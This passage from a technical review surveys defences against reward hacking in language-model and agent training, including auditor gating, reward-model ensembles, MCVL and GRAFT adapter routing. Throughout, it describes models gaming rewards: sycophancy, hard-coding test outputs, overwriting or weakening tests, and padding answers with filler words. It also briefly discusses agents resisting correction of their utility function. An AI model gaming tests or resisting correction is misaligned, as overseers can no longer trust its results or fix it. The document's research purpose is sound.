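The experiments used Llama-2-7B, an open language model, as the policy, and each was repeated with three random seeds. One task measured sycophancy, which here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees. In another, the model wrote code while able to see the test cases, and could game them by hard-coding the expected outputs or changing the tests. GPT-4 judged whether each solution gamed the tests, and hidden tests measured the share of problems the model actually solved.

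| Training | Sycophancy (%) | Helpfulness | Code gaming (%) | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 36.2 | 41.3 | 4.2 | 28.5 |
| PPO | 72.4 | 76.8 | 61.3 | 34.2 |
| PPO with a drift penalty | 58.3 | 68.2 | 48.5 | 31.8 |
| ODIN | 51.6 | 63.4 | 42.1 | 33.5 |
| InfoRM | 47.2 | 62.1 | 39.8 | 33.1 |
| Average of several reward models | 52.8 | 64.6 | 44.3 | 34.0 |
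| Highest rewards removed | 55.1 | 50.3 | 46.7 | 32.4 |
| Auditor gating | 38.4 | 77.2 | 19.6 | 35.8 |

Gating kept PPO's gain in helpfulness, and sycophancy stayed close to its starting level. Gating also cut code gaming by about two-thirds, but the model still gamed the tests nearly five times as often as before reinforcement learning. Removing rewards more than two standard deviations above the mean produced the least helpful of the trained models, which supports the earlier doubts about treating a high reward as a sign of hacking.

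A separate test shows why the auditor helped. Beigi and colleagues collected 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with rewards above 0.85. The reward model's scores averaged 0.91 for genuine responses and 0.89 for exploits, but the auditor's trust scores averaged 0.82 and 0.19. Squaring the average trust scores suggests that genuine responses would keep about 67% of their reward and exploits about 4%. The true shares would be somewhat higher if trust varies between responses, because the mean of the squared scores then exceeds the square of their mean.

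The experiments covered severities (γ) from 0, which is ordinary PPO, to 8. Task performance peaked at γ = 2 for sycophancy and for a third task on overlong answers, and at γ = 3 for code. Above those values, the gate suppressed too much genuine behaviour. At γ = 8, a genuine response with the average trust of 0.82 would keep only 20% of its reward.

The auditor works best on the kind of exploit it was trained on. An auditor trained on sycophancy detected code gaming only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.58), and gating with it reduced the gaming rate only to 48.2%. Training the auditor on all three tasks together lowered the rate to 21.4%. Wong and colleagues likewise found that their probe worked much better after training on examples of the actual hack.

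The auditor may partly have learned to recognise where a response came from, because the genuine examples come from a dataset and the exploits from a language model. The better task results suggest that it learned more than that, but a new policy might still find exploits that the hacker missed.

### When reward models disagree

A developer without a trained auditor can measure doubt by scoring each response with several reward models. Where they disagree, at least one must be wrong. A pessimistic rule lowers the reward in such cases, either by taking the minimum score or by using

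mean − λ · variance

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Unlike multiplication, subtraction lowers negative rewards as well.

Suppose three models give one response scores of 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9, and give another 5.0, 1.0 and 0.6:

| Rule | Scores 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | Scores 5.0, 1.0, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Minimum | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 2.0 | 0.2 |

The mean prefers the second response because a single model gave it a very high score. Both pessimistic rules prefer the first.

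*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of these rules for fine-tuning language models with RLHF. Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, in place of human judgement, to label pairs of answers. They then used the labels to train five much smaller reward models (typically 44 million parameters each) that differed only in their random seeds. In some runs, they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

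They first tested best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score, without updating the policy. With up to 12,500 answers per prompt, neither pessimistic rule led to overoptimisation, meaning that the score from the large model never began to fall as n increased. Taking the mean led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final score over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

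The rules helped less with PPO, where the policy learns from the scores. They reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty (coefficient 0.01) for drifting from the starting model. With a single reward model, the coefficient had to be 0.2, which noticeably hurt performance. So the ensemble's main benefit in training was to let the policy move further from the starting model without overoptimising.

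### Errors that every model shares

Disagreement between reward models reveals only the errors they don't share. If three models give a bad response scores of 5.0, 4.9 and 5.1, the variance is close to zero and the minimum is 4.9, so the response keeps almost all of its reward.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how often this matters. They pretrained five versions of T5, an older language model, from different random seeds and fine-tuned each version five times, which gave them 25 reward models for each task and model size. They could then compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining, as those of Coste and colleagues did.

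The 25 models had almost identical accuracy on ordinary test data, but their scores differed on the answers that optimisation favoured. Two models with different pretraining picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time on two of the three tasks. Models with the same pretraining were more likely to overestimate the same answers, so ensembles with varied pretraining worked better than ensembles with shared pretraining. Both kinds beat a single reward model.

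Neither kind eliminated hacking. Policies trained to write factual summaries made them too short, while policies trained for general summary quality made them too long. Chat assistants overused formulaic answer formats. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits, presumably because all the members had learned the same shortcuts from the same preference data. A policy can collect the full reward for a habit that every member scores highly, just as it can for a hack that a detector always misses.

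Eisenstein and colleagues also found that taking the minimum did worse than taking the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation. Reward models have no common zero, so one member's scores may all be 10 higher than the others'. That member will almost never give the lowest score, even for responses it rates poorly, so it will rarely affect the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

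### How pessimistic to be

The best value of λ isn't obvious. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from a single formula. They imagine an adversary who can make low scores more likely, but who pays a cost β times the KL divergence between the altered distribution and the original. The worst reward that this adversary can produce is

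r_pess = −β · log(average of e^(−r/β))

where the average runs over the reward models' scores. As β grows, altering the distribution becomes too expensive and the result approaches the mean. As β shrinks towards zero, it approaches the minimum. If the scores follow a Gaussian distribution, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

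For the example above, λ = 0.5 corresponds to β = 1. The full formula gives 2.0 for the first response and 1.2 for the second, the same order as with the variance penalty. But the variance penalty gave the second response 0.2, lower than any of its three scores. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the original scores could justify such a low value.

They still recommend the variance formula as the default for small ensembles, because finer details of the distribution are hard to estimate from a few scores. With five models, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%.

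For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues also set β equal to the coefficient of the drift penalty, though they acknowledge that the two can differ. This choice could work very badly in practice. With the coefficient of 0.01 used by Coste and colleagues, λ would be 50, a hundred times the value that worked best in their best-of-n tests. The second response would then score about −195, whereas the full formula would give it 0.61. Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments, so their derivation clarifies what each rule assumes but doesn't show which works best in training.

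Dividing the reward instead of subtracting from it avoids such extreme values. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a reciprocal discount that combines the model's uncertainty with disagreement among three simulated annotators. For instance, a factor of 1/(1 + u) would reduce a reward of 4 to 2 when the uncertainty u is 1, and to 1 when u is 3. It would never push a positive reward below zero, but it would raise negative rewards toward zero, as soft gating does.

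### Estimating doubt with one reward model

Running several large reward models on every rollout takes a lot of memory and compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less of both, such as giving one shared network several output layers or fine-tuning it several times with small add-ons. However, members that share most of their parameters may also share most of their errors, as Eisenstein and colleagues found with shared pretraining. The parameters of several reward models can also be averaged into one model, but a single model leaves no disagreement to measure.

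Miao and colleagues, whose outlier detector measures how far an answer lies from the original chatbot's answers, show that the same distance can serve as a pessimistic penalty. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the features in an answer's vector h, and the weights may be wrong by an unknown vector Δ. The error in the reward is then Δᵀh. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, it satisfies

Δᵀh ≥ −√(ΔᵀΣΔ) · √(hᵀΣ⁻¹h)

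where Σ is the covariance matrix of the original answers' vectors. The first square root measures how wrong the weights could be and is the same for every answer. The second measures how unusual the answer is, and becomes the Mahalanobis distance once Miao and colleagues measure h from a reference point such as the mean. The worst-case reward therefore falls in proportion to that distance.

This can catch an exploit that every member of an ensemble would reward, if the answer is unusual. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar idea to best-of-n sampling, subtracting λ times an uncertainty estimate from the reward. The estimate must be small for typical answers and large for atypical ones. These methods can therefore penalise a rare success, however good it is, because it is also atypical.

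*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that training a policy conservatively on a fixed dataset, so that it stays close to a reference model, can amplify reward hacking when the policy later learns from its own attempts. This differs from lowering doubtful rewards, but it is a reason to test the whole training process instead of assuming that extra caution is always safe.

### Paying for good behaviour only when the answer is right

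A developer may doubt only part of the reward, trusting the check for correctness but not the bonuses for secondary qualities such as citing sources. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about failed training runs, describes an agent that learned to collect such bonuses.

The agent was a four-billion-parameter model that answered questions by searching Wikipedia. Its main reward was F1, which measures the overlap between its answer and the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Verma added a bonus for answers supported by the retrieved text and subtracted penalties for excessive searches, repeated searches and invalid commands. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but the share of test answers that matched the reference exactly had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The run collapsed at step 1,302. Doubling the maximum response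 length didn't prevent another collapse.

The bonus and penalties, which can be written together as B, counted equally for right and wrong answers. Verma's solution was to make them depend on correctness:

reward = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · B

Here is the effect when B = 0.4:

| F1 | Multiplier on B | Reward with simple addition | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
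| 1 | 0.73 | 1.40 | 1.29 |

A completely wrong answer no longer earns anything for looking well researched. Verma prefers this smooth multiplier to a yes-or-no gate partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but computing the policy gradient doesn't involve differentiating the reward. The multiplier's advantage is that it gives partly correct answers some credit for good behaviour.

The gate also removes penalties from wrong answers. If the agent searches wastefully and B is −0.4, a wrong answer gets 0 instead of −0.4. A correct answer with the same B still gets a higher reward, 0.71, but nothing discourages wasteful searching on questions the agent gets wrong.

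Verma reports that the agent did worse without the gate, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Early evaluations used only about 36 questions per dataset, so the margin of error on each dataset was around 16 percentage points. In two later evaluations with 500 questions per dataset, the best version averaged 30.8% and 23.1% accuracy, and Verma hasn't resolved the difference.

Correctness gating also relies entirely on the correctness check. In Wong and colleagues' coding task, an answer that overwrites run_tests() would count as correct and earn both the full reward for passing and the bonuses.

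### When almost no answer is right

Verma warns that the gate fails on tasks where the policy almost never succeeds. If F1 is 0 for every answer in a group, all the rewards and advantages are 0, so the policy learns neither to answer correctly nor to search well.

For example, if one answer in 1,000 is correct and the rest earn nothing, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 contain a correct answer. Most of those groups contain only one, which gets the same advantage whatever its exact reward. The gated terms therefore have no influence in these groups, and a careful search gets no more credit than a wasteful one. The policy can learn to prefer careful searches only from groups with two or more answers that are at least partly right.

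Simple addition would still let the policy learn from these groups, but would teach it to collect bonuses for wrong answers. Verma recommends raising the success rate before applying the gate, by fine-tuning on worked examples, giving partial credit or starting with easier questions.

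## Testing or isolating an update before keeping it

A hack does damage through what the policy learns from it, so developers can also test or isolate that learning. Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), by Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, trains a copy of the agent on a suspicious piece of experience and keeps the experience only if the copy turns out no worse. Gradient routing directs what the model learns from suspicious rollouts into a part of the network that developers delete before using the model.

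### Judging a change by current values

MCVL grew out of theoretical work on agents that can rewrite themselves. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003) is a hypothetical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change serves its present objective. Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems will tend to preserve their goals, since a later version with other goals would be less likely to achieve the present ones. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) formalized this idea mathematically, showing that under some usual assumptions, an agent that can modify its utility function won't choose to.

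The result depends on which values the agent uses to judge the change, as Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) showed in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They imagine a chess-playing agent that finds a bug through which it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. If it judges the future by whatever function it will have by then, it makes the replacement, because every future then looks perfect. If it judges by its current function and foresees how its later self would play, it declines, because it would win fewer games. If it judges by its current function but doesn't foresee the effect on its own behaviour, it is indifferent and may damage itself by accident. But Everitt and colleagues also point out that the agent that declines will resist its designers' attempts to correct its original utility function if that function was wrong.

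### How MCVL checks a transition

MCVL applies this idea to value-based learners, treating each new transition for the replay buffer as a proposed change to the agent. Besides the usual network Q, which predicts future reward, the agent has a reward model R̂(s, a), which predicts the immediate proxy reward. The developer first trains both on seed data that contains no hacks. After that, every new transition (s, a, r, s′) goes through these steps:

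1. Compare r with the prediction R̂(s, a). If they differ by less than a threshold δ, store the transition and carry on training.
2. Otherwise, make two copies of the learner and give each the same number of further updates. One copy trains on the existing buffer, the other on the buffer plus the new transition.
3. Run both copies' policies from the same starting states and score them.
4. Store the transition if the copy that trained on it scores at least as high as the other. If it scores lower, discard the transition and restart the episode.

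The score for a run of n steps is

R̂(s₀, a₀) + γ · R̂(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹ · R̂(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿ · Q(sₙ, aₙ)

averaged over the runs. The networks in this formula stay frozen at the values they had when the transition arrived. A copy that has learned to chase the new reward therefore doesn't get to grade itself.

The threshold in the first step only saves computing time. Opryshko and colleagues added the restart in the last step after an early failure. When they let an episode continue after a rejection, a second hacking transition was sometimes accepted. The buffer no longer contained the steps leading up to that transition, so the copy couldn't learn to reach it, and the copy's score didn't fall.

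### The spurious +5 in Box Moving

Opryshko and colleagues built a small game, Box Moving, to demonstrate the check. The agent moves up and down a corridor where some cells have arrows. Stepping on an arrow pushes a box in that direction, and the designers want the box to go up. In the full version, a faulty reward system also gives the agent +5 whenever it steps on a cell at the bottom. To collect this reward repeatedly, the agent has to keep stepping on a down-arrow.

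Suppose, as a simplification, that the box earns +1 each time it moves up and −1 each time it moves down. In ten moves, an honest agent that alternates between two up-arrows collects 10. A hacking agent that alternates between the faulty cell and a down-arrow collects 5 × 5 − 5 = 20, so an ordinary learner learns the hack.

MCVL first trains its networks in a safe version of the game that lacks the faulty cell. When the agent later receives its first +5, the prediction is far off, which triggers the check. The copy that trains on the +5 learns to go back and forth at the bottom. But the frozen reward model was never trained on the bonus, so in the simplified example this copy scores −5 and the other scores 10. MCVL therefore discards the transition. Because the reward model doesn't train on the +5, the next one will trigger another check.

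In a third version of the game, the +5 cell is at the top, where collecting it doesn't interfere with moving the box up. The copy that trains on it scores no worse, so MCVL keeps the transition, which a rule that rejected every surprising reward would have discarded.

However, nothing in the agent's data marks the +5 at the bottom as spurious. If the designers had added a genuine bonus there, worth more to them than the box, MCVL would have rejected it too. MCVL protects whatever the seed data rewarded, as the theory of agents that defend their original utility function suggests.

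### A guarantee with a margin of 2ε

Let J(π) be the return that policy π can expect under the intended reward, and Ĵ(π) its score from the frozen networks. Write π⁺ for the copy that trained on the new transition and π⁰ for the copy that didn't. Opryshko and colleagues assume that the score is never off by more than ε for either copy, so |Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ ε. If MCVL accepts the transition, then Ĵ(π⁺) ≥ Ĵ(π⁰), and therefore

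J(π⁺) ≥ Ĵ(π⁺) − ε ≥ Ĵ(π⁰) − ε ≥ J(π⁰) − 2ε

If it rejects the transition, then Ĵ(π⁺) < Ĵ(π⁰), and

J(π⁺) ≤ Ĵ(π⁺) + ε < Ĵ(π⁰) + ε ≤ J(π⁰) + 2ε

An accepted transition can thus lower the intended return by at most 2ε, and a rejected one would have raised it by less than 2ε. Suppose that ε is 3 and the copy without the transition has a true return of 50. MCVL will always reject the transition if the copy with it has a true return below 44, and always accept it if that return is 56 or above. Between those values, MCVL may accept or reject the transition.

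The error ε comes partly from the reward model and partly from Q. If ε_R and ε_Q are their largest errors relative to the intended reward, and the runs use the true environment and are numerous enough to average out chance, then

ε ≤ (1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ) · ε_R + γⁿ · ε_Q

The gridworld experiments mostly used γ = 0.95 and n = 30, which gives ε ≤ 15.7 · ε_R + 0.21 · ε_Q. A longer run relies more on the reward model and less on Q, which usually helps because Q was never trained on the copies' new behaviour.

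The bound probably overstates the loss from a single decision. The same evaluator scores both copies, so if it overrates them by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly. But the assumption is hard to meet, because the evaluator must also be accurate about the hacking policy, which visits situations that the seed data may not contain. The guarantee also applies to only one decision at a time, so losses of up to 2ε per accepted transition could add up over a long series. It doesn't cover transitions that skip the check because their rewards looked normal.

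### Results on seven tasks

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with ten random seeds each:

| Task | Exploit | Source of hack-free data |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | A faulty cell pays +5 | Version without the cell |
| Absent Supervisor | A shortcut costs reward only while a supervisor is present | Version with the supervisor always present |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket makes every tomato look watered | Version without the bucket |
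| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch makes unwanted rocks pay +10 | Version without the switch |
| Reacher (robot arm) | Holding still in a small hidden region for 15 steps pays +50 | Random movements |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | Hard impacts at speed corrupt a sensor and inflate the reward | Random movements |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | A low front end at speed has the same effect | Random movements |

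The ordinary learners hacked the reward. In all seven tasks, MCVL's final performance was close to that of an agent trained directly on the intended reward, and in three of the gridworlds MCVL reached that level sooner. In the robot tasks, a policy that stopped learning after the seed data did much worse than MCVL, so the MCVL agent kept improving after that point.

Opryshko and colleagues examined whether a penalty for drifting from the safe starting policy might have been a simpler defence. They calculated whether any penalty weight would rank the agent with the intended reward above both the safe policy and the hacking one. In Rocks and Diamonds, no weight did so for any seed. In Box Moving, a suitable weight existed for between 0% and 60% of seeds, depending on how they measured drift and drew actions from the learned values.

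The MCVL experiments relied on resources that a developer might lack. The main experiments scored the copies by running them in the real simulator. In Tomato Watering, MCVL prevented hacking only when the experimenters also supplied a model that tracked the true state of the tomatoes, which is the information the bucket hides. In Box Moving, however, a small network trained on 50 episodes of random play worked as well as the simulator.

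### Which parts of the check matter

Tests of several variants in Box Moving show why the method is so elaborate. When the agent discarded every surprising reward without checking it, it did not reach the best policy, because some of them were legitimate and informative.

Comparing the policy before and after a single gradient step didn't reliably prevent hacking, because one step hardly changes what an agent does. By the time its behaviour shifts, the reward model and Q have already learned the bonus and rate the new behaviour highly. The check needs enough updates for a transition to visibly change behaviour, and the experiments used 500 per copy in Box Moving and 5,000 to 10,000 elsewhere.

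Punishing a rejected transition also worked less well than discarding it. This variant stored the transition with a large negative reward, which discouraged hacking in both the live agent and the copies, since they train on the same buffer. A copy trained on a new hacking transition then no longer learned to hack, so its score was a less reliable warning.

Without any seed training in the safe version, MCVL did no better than an ordinary learner. Some runs avoided the hack after 100 steps of this training and all did after 300, even though most hadn't yet found the best policy for the safe version. The evaluator apparently needs only a rough estimate of what the designers want.

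The strongest challenge to MCVL's check comes from a simpler method that omits it. Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after the seed training and let the agent learn from its predictions instead of the observed rewards. This method needs much less computation, and it matched the agent trained on the intended reward in five of the seven tasks. In Absent Supervisor, nine of its ten seeds ended below the worst seed trained on the intended reward, while MCVL did not fail there. It also hacked the reward in Tomato Watering, but that comparison isn't fair because it lacked the model of the real tomatoes. The clear evidence that the check itself helps therefore comes mostly from one gridworld. In one Ant run, the policy learned to exploit errors in the frozen reward model, which suggests that the simpler method is also more fragile.

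MCVL detected hacking transitions less consistently when the task looked different from the seed data. This happened in Absent Supervisor when the number of supervisors rose from 1 to 10, which changed only the image that the networks received.

### Cost, and exploits the evaluator already values

Training took 1.8 times as long as usual for Reacher, 3.0 times for Ant and 4.2 times for HalfCheetah, mostly depending on how often a surprising reward set off a check. In Ant, a single check takes 20,000 updates and 200,000 simulated steps, while the whole run lasts a million steps. If an update to a copy takes about as long as an ordinary training step, a threefold slowdown allows time for only about a hundred checks.

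Opryshko and colleagues tested only value-based learners. Running thousands of trial updates for each suspicious answer would hardly be practical for a language model that trains for 400 steps, as in Wong and colleagues' coding task. A developer would need a forecast that takes far less compute, or would have to check whole groups of answers together.

MCVL also can't stop an exploit that its evaluator already scores highly. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of the boat-racing agent that kept hitting the same targets. If the reward model has learned that targets are worth points, each hit matches its prediction and triggers no check. Even if a check ran, the copy of the agent that keeps circling would score well and pass. They recommend using MCVL alongside better reward design.

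### Confining the update to a removable adapter

Gradient routing doesn't assess whether an update is good. Cloud and colleagues introduced it in 2024 and tested it in reinforcement learning only on a tiny network in a 5 × 5 gridworld. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to language models under the name GRAFT.

They freeze the original model and add two small sets of neurons, called adapters, to every layer. If a layer's feed-forward block computes MLP(x), the new layer computes

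MLP(x) + g_R(x) + g_F(x)

where g_R is the retain adapter and g_F the forget adapter. In an eight-billion-parameter model, the two together add about 0.7% to the parameters. A detector then determines which adapter learns from each rollout:

| Rollout | Adapters switched on | Retain adapter | Forget adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | Both | Learns | Learns |
| Flagged as a hack | Both | Doesn't learn | Learns at double strength |
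| From an "anchor" task | Retain only | Learns | Doesn't learn |

After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter and uses the remaining model. The anchor tasks let the model practice without the adapter during training, ideally on problems where hacking is impossible.

The main difference from a penalty is that a flagged hack keeps its full reward, so the policy has no incentive to evade the detector. Without the doubling, a flagged hack would change half as many parameters as an unflagged one, so the policy would learn it more slowly and drift towards hacks that the detector misses.

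When GRAFT computes advantages, it subtracts the mean reward of the unflagged answers only. In the earlier group of eight answers, with two successes, two flagged hacks and four failures, subtracting the mean of all eight would give each success +1 and each failure −1. The retain adapter doesn't learn from the hacks, so its advantages would sum to −2 and it would mostly learn what to avoid. With the mean of the six unflagged answers, each success gets +1.33 and each failure −0.67, so the retain adapter's advantages sum to zero. Each hack gets +1.33 in the forget adapter.

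Ward and colleagues found that LoRA, the usual kind of adapter, separated the two behaviours less well than adapters made of separate neurons. Two LoRA adapters both add a correction to the same weight matrix, so an unflagged rollout tends to push them in the same direction and they learn similar things. Adapters made of separate neurons avoid this problem.

### When the detector has a blind spot

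The main reinforcement learning experiment used Countdown-Code, the arithmetic task where Khalifa and colleagues had reduced cheating with penalties and a nearly perfect detector. Ward and colleagues deliberately used a detector that caught every answer that replaced the test with one that always passes, but missed answers that removed the rule about using each number once or swapped in an easier problem.

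After the same kind of initial fine-tuning on partly cheating solutions, Qwen3-8B hacked on 4.7% of problems. Further training with a penalty on flagged answers stopped the model from replacing the test, but it learned to remove the number rule on about 26% of problems, a hack the detector did not flag.

With GRAFT, the full model replaced the test on up to 38% of problems during training. After the forget adapter was deleted, the model hacked on 1.6%, below its starting rate. On a version of the task where cheating is impossible, it solved 79.2% of problems, up from 60.2% before training, although the paper's text gives the gain as roughly 16 points. The GRAFT figures are averages over eight seeds. When Ward and colleagues trained both adapters on everything and then deleted one, the model did equally well on the task but hacked on about 22% of problems, so the routing accounted for the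 lower hacking rate. Training on the anchor problems alone taught no hacking but improved the arithmetic only slightly.

GRAFT had less of an advantage when only half the prompts allowed cheating. In that setting, inoculation prompting, which means instructing the model to cheat during training and then dropping the instruction, worked just as well.

Six smaller tasks used a model of 135 million parameters. In one, the model earns 1.0 for a correct answer and, on questions about colour such as "What color is a banana?", another 0.1 for each filler word such as "actually" or "indeed". The detector misses "indeed", and training with a penalty led the model to write it consistently. Across the six tasks, penalties and screening nearly eliminated the hacks that the detector could detect but left high rates of those it missed. GRAFT left the fewest hacks overall.

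In these small tasks, however, the detector did affect the reward, because a fifth of the rollouts, the anchors, came from the same task with a penalty on flagged answers. Leaving out the anchors reduced performance to near zero in two tasks and below the untrained model in a third, so routing alone wasn't enough in those three tasks. In Countdown-Code, leaving them out made no significant difference.

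### Why deletion also removes hacks that nobody flagged

Little of the undetected hacking survived the deletion, even though an undetected hack updates both adapters. One of the three reasons Ward and colleagues suggest is that the policy may settle on a detected hack and then be under no pressure to find another, which they saw in Countdown-Code.

The forget adapter may also make undetected hacks likely before the retain adapter has learned them. When a policy chooses among a few options, the update toward a rewarded option is proportional to 1 minus its current probability. An option with a probability of 2% gets a factor of 0.98, while one at 90% gets only 0.1. If the forget adapter has already raised a hack's probability to 90%, rewarding the hack teaches the retain adapter little. Finally, the forget adapter may already contain features related to hacking, so an update strengthens those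 instead of building new ones in the retain adapter. Ward and colleagues call their evidence for this weak.

All three explanations require the detected hacks to have something in common with the undetected ones. In an addition task, when the experimenters swapped the filler words that the detector caught with those it missed, the final model hacked about 60% of the time. A detector that missed hacks at random did less harm. Even when the detector caught only a tenth of the detectable hacks, GRAFT often reduced hacking substantially. It beat penalties at every level of recall tested, though task performance often fell somewhat.

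They also tried routing without reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on the Terminal-Wrench transcripts. Half of the transcripts contained hacks, and the method received labels for only a fifth of those. When a prompt told the models to cheat on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT model never did, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30%. Without that prompt, the models from nearly every method cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. They trained only one model per method, and the labelled hacks were a random sample, whereas a real detector would make systematic errors that are harder to handle.

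### Useful learning lost with the adapter

Honest, unflagged answers train both adapters, so deleting the forget adapter can remove real skills. Ward and colleagues measured this by giving the Countdown-Code model other coding problems in unfamiliar formats. In four of the five formats, the full model hacked about as often as the original model, but deleting the forget adapter lowered its performance by 3 to 7 percentage points. If the detector flags a legitimate success by mistake, only the forget adapter learns from it, so more of that learning would be lost when the adapter is deleted.

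GRAFT can also run out of honest answers to learn from. In one version of a sorting task, the policy tried the hack on every prompt, including those where it couldn't work, and never produced the intended behaviour. A penalty did slightly better there because it made honest attempts more worthwhile.

The policy that generates the rollouts hacks the reward freely throughout training because its forget adapter stays on. This is harmless in an arithmetic exercise but could do harm when agents have network access, because deleting the adapter afterwards doesn't undo what they did during training.

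This method takes little computation compared with MCVL. Each update takes about as much as one for ordinary adapters of the same total size, and most runs reach their final reward in about the same number of steps.

### What a developer has to know beforehand

MCVL needs examples of acceptable behaviour, and GRAFT needs a detector for some bad behaviour. In the gridworlds, MCVL's examples came from versions of the game with the exploit removed, which requires someone to know about the exploit. A developer who knows enough to remove it can often fix the task itself. The robot tasks are more encouraging because the examples came from random movements, which almost never triggered the exploits, so nobody had to identify the exploits first.

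That works only if the early data are clean, which is hard to confirm when the exploit is unknown. Language models often start from data that other models wrote. This data may include unprompted cheating, as it did in Khalifa and colleagues' experiments. If similar examples got into MCVL's seed data, the evaluator could learn to score the exploit highly and approve it from then on.

GRAFT tolerates contaminated data better, but it needs at least one recognisable form of the hack. In Wong and colleagues' coding task, a developer might flag only test functions that return immediately, and hope that deleting the forget adapter also stops the model from writing tests that print values without checking them. Whether this works depends on how the model represents the two forms of the hack, which the developer can't tell from the detector's reports.

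## Delaying credit until the outcome is checked

A developer who can't tell from a detector's reports whether an answer is a hack can hold back its reward until a slower, more reliable check has run. The process has four steps:

1. Store the rollout with its provisional score and the probability that the policy gave to each of its tokens.
2. Run the slower check. Meanwhile, the policy can keep training on rollouts that have already passed through it.
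3. Release the provisional score, correct it, or cancel it.
4. Compute the advantages from the final rewards and update the policy.

In Wong and colleagues' coding task, the slower check could run each answer against the original tests on a separate machine. An answer provisionally scored 3.5 keeps that score if it passes. If it fails, the developer can either lower the score to 0.5, the usual reward for code that only compiles, or leave the answer out of the update. GRPO compares each answer with the rest of its group, so all 16 answers to a problem have to wait for the slowest check.

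The developer could instead train on the provisional score immediately and retract it later. But by then the first update may have led the policy to produce many more hacks, and a correction computed on the changed policy won't exactly reverse that update. Corrections are easier with value-based learners, because the developer can edit the reward in the replay buffer and the learner will sample the transition again. The network still keeps what it learned from the wrong reward until later updates overwrite it.

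### Late rewards and late checks

Rewards often arrive late even when no one delays them. A chess program trained to win may receive its reward only when the game ends, and training then has to credit moves it made much earlier. This teaches the program to plan for distant outcomes.

During a verification delay, the rollout has ended and has a provisional score, but the developer waits for a check before using that score. If the check covers only the finished rollout and the policy can't influence the check, the delay doesn't give the policy a reason to plan further ahead.

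Some checks combine both kinds of delay. Suppose a developer rewards a code change only if users report no errors during the following month. The reward depends on events after the rollout, so training favours anything that reduces error reports, including code that hides its errors.

### Samples from an older policy

If a training step takes two minutes and a check takes ten, pausing for each check makes training take six times as long. Training can continue during the checks, but each reward then arrives about five updates late and applies to an answer from an older policy.

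Importance weights correct for this. The update multiplies each old sample by

w = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

so that answers the current policy would give more often count for more. On average this recovers what fresh samples would have shown, as long as the old policy gave some probability to everything the new one does. But a few samples may end up with most of the weight.

Suppose 2% of the stored answers use a certain method. If the current policy uses it 10% of the time, those answers get a weight of 5 and the rest get about 0.92. The variance of the weights is 0.33, and 256 stored answers have an effective sample size of about 193, meaning they carry about as much information as 193 fresh ones. If the current policy uses the method 50% of the time, the weight of those answers rises to 25, the variance rises to 11.8, and the effective sample size falls to about 20.

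Small changes also compound over a long answer, because its weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If each of 500 tokens has become 1% more likely, the answer's weight is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145.

GRPO avoids such products by weighting each token separately and clipping the ratio, which reduces the variance but biases the update. With a clipping band of ±0.2, a token with a positive advantage gets no further reinforcement once it has become more than 20% more likely than it was under the old policy. If its probability has instead fallen to a quarter of the old value, it gets only a quarter of the usual credit. Confirming a good answer late may therefore change the policy little if the policy has since moved away from that answer.

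### Measurements from asynchronous training

Few developers delay a language model's rewards to verify them, but many train on answers generated by earlier versions of the model. They use asynchronous systems, in which some machines generate answers while others update the model, so training doesn't have to wait for the longest answer in each batch. Experiments on these systems show roughly how much a verification delay would hurt training.

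Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. The machines that generated answers received the latest policy only once every S updates, so the average answer was (S − 1)/2 updates old. This table shows how many updates each run completed before its reward suddenly collapsed, with the same results for both models:

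| Learning rate | S = 8 | S = 16 | S = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
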